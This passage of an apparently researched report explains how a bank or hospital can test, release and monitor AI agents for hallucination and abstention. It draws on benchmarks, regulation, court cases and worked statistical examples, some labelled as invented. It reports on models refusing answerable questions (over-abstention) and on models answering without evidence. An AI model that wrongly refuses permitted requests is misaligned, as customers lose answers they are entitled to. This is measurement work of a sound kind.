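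Some of the extra uncertainty may be an artefact, because adding an answer option can enlarge the prediction set even if the model is no less certain about the medical question. GPT-4.1 was also an exception in some settings, where its accuracy rose along with its uncertainty. The abstention result is more useful for a hospital, because it suggests including "not enough information" among the permitted outputs instead of relying on the model to produce it unprompted.

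Even with abstention listed as an option, the model rarely abstained when it should have. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the questions with details removed and judged that 77.55% of them called for abstention. The model abstained on only 13.16% of those (its recall), and 71.43% of its abstentions were correct. The smallest sample that fits these percentages has 49 questions, of which 38 would have called for abstention. The model would have abstained on seven questions and been right on five. If that was the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from about 4% to 28%, so even at the top of the range the model would have answered most of the questions it should have declined.

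Exam questions are also easier than ordinary practice in one respect, because the model chooses from a short list of answers, which a patient's record doesn't provide. If the record doesn't mention an allergy, the patient may have none or nobody may have asked, and the agent has to distinguish these cases. Reporting "no known allergies" when nobody asked is the same kind of error as telling the customer with the 2024 deposit that withdrawal is free.

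### A simulated bank

The published test closest to this report's bank is τ-Banking, part of the *τ-Knowledge* benchmark (2026). A language model plays a customer of a financial technology company. The agent has to search the company's documents, work out which policies apply, and use software tools to change the customer's account. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, built the benchmark and says the collection has 698 documents in 21 product categories, totaling about 195,000 tokens.

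At launch, even leading models with generous reasoning settings completed only about a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt. They struggled to find the right document among many linked ones and to apply complicated internal rules. Newer models probably score higher, and Sierra has an interest in showing that the problem is hard, so a bank should treat this result as a reason to run its own test.

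*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes how this series of tests is scored. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. This method avoids the grading errors of language models and accepts any sequence of steps that leads to the right result. But it cannot show whether the agent told the customer the truth. An agent could misstate the fee and then close the right deposit, and the database would still be correct.

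The same researchers introduced a measure of consistency, called pass^k. If p is an agent's chance of completing a given task on one attempt, then

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks

which is the chance that k separate attempts all succeed. Suppose one agent always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, while a second agent has an even chance on every task. Both complete 50% of tasks on one attempt. Over eight attempts, the first agent still scores 50% and the second scores 0.4%. The first agent is easier to deploy, because the bank can find out which requests it handles and send the rest to staff.

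### What the rules require

Neither the main AI rules nor the sector rules set a maximum hallucination rate. They mostly require companies to choose a suitable standard and show that they have met it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a measurement. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions must declare that level and the metrics used. The provider chooses the metrics, so it could satisfy the wording by declaring 95% accuracy without reporting how often the system should have abstained.

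An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The listed uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and helping a court research the law. They do not include answering questions about a bank's deposit fees or helping a law firm research the law. Article 15 will therefore not apply to many of the agents that this report describes.

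The Act's transparency duty is broader and has applied since August 2026. Article 50 requires providers to design a system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, but it does not require the system's answers to be accurate.

Financial supervisors treat these errors as part of model risk, the danger of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that shaped practice in the United States. It asked banks to have people independent of the developers test each model and monitor its results. It described a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score better than a generated paragraph about fees. Similar principles from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, in force since 2024, expressly cover AI. Neither document sets a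 maximum error rate.

British consumer rules may matter more for a customer-service agent. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to communicate so that customers can make properly informed decisions. A fluent reply that states the wrong fee does not meet this requirement, however accurate the agent is on average.

In medicine, US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. EU law requires an outside assessment of most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, along with clinical evidence that it performs as the maker intends. The maker proposes how to measure that performance and defends the choice.

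The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls confidently stated false content "confabulation". In its voluntary 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST suggests that organisations check sources and citations before release and in use, but it sets no pass mark.

Court rules are stricter because they apply to each document individually. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 rule change that requires verification in filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". In effect, this allows no invented authorities, so a lawyer cannot answer a complaint about one fake case by showing that the other 40 cases cited are real.

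### Who answers for a wrong statement

A Canadian tribunal dealt with the question in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's actual policy ruled out claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply included a link to the page explaining this.

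Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had relied on what it told him. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

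The sum is small, and a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply to the bank. Suppose the bank's agent tells the 2024 customer that withdrawal is free and links to the current policy, which doesn't mention older deposits. The customer withdraws and loses $15. The link would give the bank only limited help, because the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have had to check one part of the website against another.

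*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that in a later German case, decided in May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in its AI Overview, the summary above search results. The court treated the summary as Google's "own statement", so Google could not rely on the protection search engines have when they only display other people's pages. The article is a secondary source, so its account needs checking against the judgment. It also gives 1,598 American cases of AI-made citations by June 2026, although Vaquill found only 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database four months later.

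Professionals answer for their work in a similar way. In the court cases above, judges criticised or fined the people who relied on the invented material, and the chatbots' makers were not parties. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report priced at about 440,000 Australian dollars after readers found invented references and a made-up quotation. Responsibility stayed with the user of the AI tool in each of these cases, although a contract with the tool's maker might decide who finally bears the cost.

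### Whether disclaimers and review are enough

Of the two safeguards commonly thought to make an imperfect agent safe for a company to use, warning users is weaker than having a person check the output. Air Canada's link was more useful than a typical disclaimer because it led to the correct rule, but the tribunal still found against the airline. The earlier experiments on wording also suggest that general warnings do little for people who have no better way to find the answer.

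The case for review is stronger. A lawyer who looks up every authority will find every invented one, and the check takes minutes with a free database. The device rule in the United States, the court rule quoted above and the human-oversight provisions of the AI Act all depend on a person checking the output. Charlotin's database contains only cases in which review failed or never happened. It omits drafts that lawyers corrected before filing, so it cannot show how often review works.

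Review can fail when people think the software has already checked its output, because they then have little reason to repeat the check. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a case in which lawyers acting for the insurer State Farm filed seven invented citations across eight documents. The lawyer who had used the AI believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations, but it did not check them.

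A court's warning does not always stop lawyers from citing invented cases either. Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that in June 2026, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had to correct a brief that cited invented cases, and the corrected version contained more of them. The lawyers in *Mata* made a related mistake when they asked the same chatbot for copies of the cases it had invented. A check is of little use unless it relies on a different source from the one that produced the error.

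Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Classifying scans takes finer judgement than looking up a case number, so the drop would probably be smaller for a simple citation check. A similar drop is a reasonable concern when people review medical summaries or legal arguments, because the draft can shape what they look for.

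Reviewers are also bad at noticing omissions. A lawyer can look up each case cited in a brief, but nothing in the brief shows that the agent left out the leading case. DeLucia and colleagues found that automatic graders miss harmful omissions too, so automatic screening does not yet solve this problem.

A company can measure its reviewers much as it measures its agent. Suppose the bank's staff approve every reply before it goes out, and 6.7% of the drafts contain an unsupported claim. The bank slips 50 drafts with known errors into the queue without telling the reviewers which they are, and the reviewers stop 38, or 76%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, about 1.6% of all replies still reach customers with an unsupported claim. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%, so the 1.6% figure could be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.5%.

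The planted errors should include the kinds that the agent makes. If reviewers stop every invented fee but pass half of the replies based on the superseded policy, more careful reading will not help much, because the old policy supports those replies. The bank would do better to show each reviewer the cited clause and its dates beside the customer's opening date. It also has to remove the planted drafts before they go out, or the test will misinform customers.

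## Designing a test for one deployment

Published tests use other organisations' documents and questions, so they don't show how a bank's agent will perform with that bank's customers. Suppose the agent answers general questions (such as how to open an account), answers questions about fees and terms, and closes deposits on request. The bank wants to know which of these three jobs it can let the agent do.

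### Fixing the documents and collecting questions

The test team first records everything that could change the results, including the model version, its instructions, the search settings, the tools, and the validity dates of every document. The test copy of the document index should match the live one, including its faults. If a superseded policy is still in the live index, deleting it from the test copy would hide the agent's most likely error, which is answering from the old policy.

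Each expected answer is based on one version of the documents. Today the agent should decline to quote a fee for the June 2024 deposit. If the bank later approves the memo with the $15 fee, declining becomes over-abstention, and the old answer key would mark the correct reply wrong.

The questions should come from real customers, drawn at random from call transcripts and messages, with no more than one per customer. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Banking Done Right*, describe a different method used at Ryt Bank in Malaysia, where a language model drafted 2,000 test conversations and experts corrected them. That is a good way to get rare cases, but it can miss how people actually write, which can affect whether they get an answer. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people in the first pilot of GOV.UK Chat, which answers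 from official British government guidance, got no answer because of how they had phrased the question. The team then taught the system to ask clarifying questions.

The bank picks 300 customer questions for each job and makes two versions of each. One version includes the evidence needed to answer the question. In the other, the tester removes the passage containing the answer, leaves only the superseded policy, or supplies two conflicting policies without dates. In *K-FinHallu*, a test built from Korean financial documents, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the passage containing the answer with similar ones that lacked it, and people then checked that the answer was missing. For deposit closures, the tester changes the account record instead, for example by adding a court freeze.

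Two experts label every case before any model answers it, because a fluent answer could sway them. They work separately and record whether the evidence is sufficient, what the right reply is and which claim decides it. If they disagree about what the policy means, the bank should probably rewrite the policy.

The bank also sets its penalties and limits in advance. The thresholds follow from the penalties by the formula given earlier.

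| Job | Points lost for an error | Confidence threshold | Highest acceptable selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Fees and terms | 9 | 90% | 2% |
| Closing a deposit | 99 | 99% | 0.5% |

The last two limits are the same as Ryt Bank's, which allows hallucinations in at most 2% of general enquiries and 0.5% of payments. Chua and colleagues report that hallucinations appeared in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the live logs, but they don't give a sample size. Three errors in 200 cases would also give 1.5%, and the true rate could then be nearly 4%.

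These 900 pairs are hidden from the developers, who tune the agent on other questions. Each time they adjust the agent after seeing its score on the hidden pairs, the score becomes a little less trustworthy, so the bank should replace some of the questions regularly. A supplier that hosts the model could also see the questions as they arrive. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for private tests.

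### Tracing a failure to its stage

For each case, the bank logs three stages separately and attributes a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong.

| Stage | What the log keeps | Example of a failure | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The passages and versions returned, and whether they were sufficient | The search returned only the superseded policy | Filter documents by date |
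| Answer | Each claim, its citation and its label | The agent had the current policy but applied the $40 fee to a 2024 deposit | Change the instructions or the model |
| Action | Every attempted tool call | The agent tried to close a frozen deposit | Block the call in software |

### How many cases the bank needs

Suppose the agent makes no serious errors in n independent cases. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

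upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of 300 cases finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error raises the number of cases needed for the same bound by more than half.

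| To show that the error rate is below | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | About 475 |
| 0.5% | About 600 | About 950 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,750 |

The agent also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the strictest limit in the table, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time.

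The cases count in full only if they are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the correlation between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. If the bank wrote ten versions of a question about each of 30 clauses, and the agent always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the 300 questions would count as only 30 independent cases. If the agent then made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be near 10%.

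The mix of questions matters too. Half the hidden set is unanswerable by design, but suppose experts find that only 10% of real questions about fees are. Here are some invented results for that job:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly or without support | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answerable questions | 264 | 6 | 30 |
| 300 unanswerable questions | – | 30 | 270 |

On the test itself, the agent answers half the questions and 12% of its answers are errors. To estimate what customers will experience, the bank weights each row by its share of real traffic:

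coverage = 0.9 × 270/300 + 0.1 × 30/300 = 82%

selective risk = (0.9 × 6/300 + 0.1 × 30/300) / 0.82 = 3.4%

If a policy change doubled the share of unanswerable questions to 20%, selective risk would rise to 4.9% with no change in the agent.

Splitting the set evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions is good for finding missed abstentions but inefficient for estimating selective risk. About 95% of the variance in that estimate comes from the 300 answerable questions, because they represent 90% of the traffic. Adding answerable questions would therefore reduce the estimate's uncertainty far more than adding pairs.

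### Why one run is too few

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a family counted only if the model got every variant right in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

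The bank's agent may be more consistent than that on its own questions. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Their models also worked without tools or documents, although an agent that searches has more steps that can vary from run to run.

An agent that always fails on the same questions is easier to deploy than one that fails at random. Running each question four times will largely show which kind an agent is. Averaging the runs also makes the results more stable. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of single test runs had the same verdict across three repeats, but averaging removed most of the noise.

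Extra runs don't replace extra questions, though. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that answering each question four times halves the variance of the score, and that no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. An agent that answers 300 questions four times each without a serious error has been tested on 300 independent cases, not 1,200.

The bank should also vary the wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" can't be trusted with real customers. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in ability had improved reliability only slightly.

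### The results and the release decision

All the numbers below are invented. Each is an average over four runs. The first five rows are weighted to match real traffic, where 5% of general questions and 10% of requests in the other two jobs are unanswerable. For closures, an error is a wrong action, and abstaining means not closing the deposit.

| | General questions | Fees and terms | Closing a deposit |
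|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 82% | 81% |
| Selective risk | 2.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 95% upper bound on selective risk | 4.5% | 5.5% | About 1% |
| Unsupported claims, as a share of all claims | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Replies with at least one unsupported claim | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Missed abstentions | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Over-abstention | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Answerable cases handled correctly in all four runs | 88% | 79% | 84% |

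The table needs both rows about unsupported claims because the share of claims that are unsupported can be much smaller than the share of responses that contain one. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial research agents, found hallucinations in 0.03% to 2.38% of claims, depending on the system, but in 0.9% to 47.0% of responses.

General questions pass, because even the upper bound is below the 5% limit. The bank can release that job.

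The agent fails on fees and terms. It earns 54 points per 100 questions after losing nine for each error, which is much better than declining every question. But that score lets convenience for many customers offset losses for a few, and the bank set a separate limit to prevent this. Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety violations out of their overall score and treat them as hard constraints, because an average can hide rare but severe harm.

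Suppose the bank finds from the logs that the superseded policy caused 24 of the 30 missed abstentions and four of the six wrong answers. Removing that policy from the index could reduce selective risk to about 1%, but the upper bound would still be about 2.6%. Because the bank used these questions to design the repair, it needs new ones, most of them answerable, to check whether the repair worked. Until then, staff can approve the agent's draft replies about fees.

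Closures are harder to decide. The agent closed no deposit wrongly, but 300 pairs are too few to show that its error rate is below 0.5%. The bank could double the number of pairs. It could also limit the damage of an error, as Ryt Bank does by showing the customer a summary of each transfer to approve, decline or edit. With a similar screen, a customer would catch the wrong deposit but might approve the closure of a frozen one, so software has to block that separately. With both safeguards, a limited release seems reasonable.

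### Re-testing after a change

A new model can tend toward the opposite error from the old one. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the same 404 cases. GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 times and wrongly answered without evidence 14 times, while Gemini wrongly refused 3 times and wrongly answered without evidence 44 times. If the bank had tuned its instructions to make GPT-4o less hesitant and then switched to Gemini, those instructions could have made Gemini answer without evidence even more often.

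The bank should therefore run the whole hidden set again after any change to the model, its instructions or the search system. When a document changes, experts must first relabel every question it affects. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a similar routine, in which each change should improve at least one of six criteria, such as groundedness or completeness, without harming the others.

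Miller recommends comparing the two versions question by question, which gives a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy. Suppose the old version gets 270 of 300 questions right and the new one gets 276. Treating the results as separate samples gives the two-point gain a margin of error of 4.6 points. Pairing them by question reduces the margin to 2.4 points if the new version fixed ten answers and broke four. The gain could still be due to chance, but the comparison also identifies four new errors to read.

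### Following the agent in use

Even a good test can't anticipate everything customers will do, so a gradual release makes sense. GOV.UK Chat opened to users of the government's app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. By the official launch seven weeks later, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported the same performance as in the recent pilot. Measured accuracy had risen from 76% to 90% over the pilots. Outside checks are useful too. LITRG, a British group that campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, tried the live system on common tax questions in May 2026 and had mixed results.

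Staff should also check a random sample of the answers that nobody flagged, as when testing the grader. In *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026), checking the riskiest 20% of the links between concepts in a set of answers found about 60% of the hallucinated links, so a reviewer who checked only those would have missed the remaining roughly 40%.

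Cho and colleagues had the same difficulty in a field test of a live financial assistant. Reviewers flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for errors of any kind. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 hallucinations, from which the researchers estimated a hallucination rate of 21.9% across all answers. This estimate assumes that none of the 1,305 unflagged answers contained a hallucination. If 5% of them did, the rate would be about 25%. Of the confirmed cases, 65 were answers the assistant should have withheld and only 11 were needless refusals.

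How often to check live answers is unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, lists the timing of checks and the balance between automated and human review as open questions.

Suppose 3% of answers are normally wrong, and staff check 100 random answers a week. An alarm set at eight errors would go off by chance in about 1% of weeks, but if the error rate doubled to 6%, it would detect the rise in only about one week in four. Pooling four weeks of samples, with the alarm set at 20 errors, would detect the same rise about 80% of the time. For answers about fees, where a month of errors could affect many customers, the bank would do better to check more answers each week.

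Declined questions need following up too, since a customer who gets no answer may ring the bank, ask again or give up. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that does part of this follow-up. When no evidence covers a question, the system marks it as a failed search or a gap in the documents and sends it to the people who maintain the search or the documents. Staff review these cases before anything changes, and the system keeps them for later tests.

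The bank could also record what happened next. If customers with older deposits keep calling a branch after the agent declines, the bank has good reason to approve the memo with the $15 fee.
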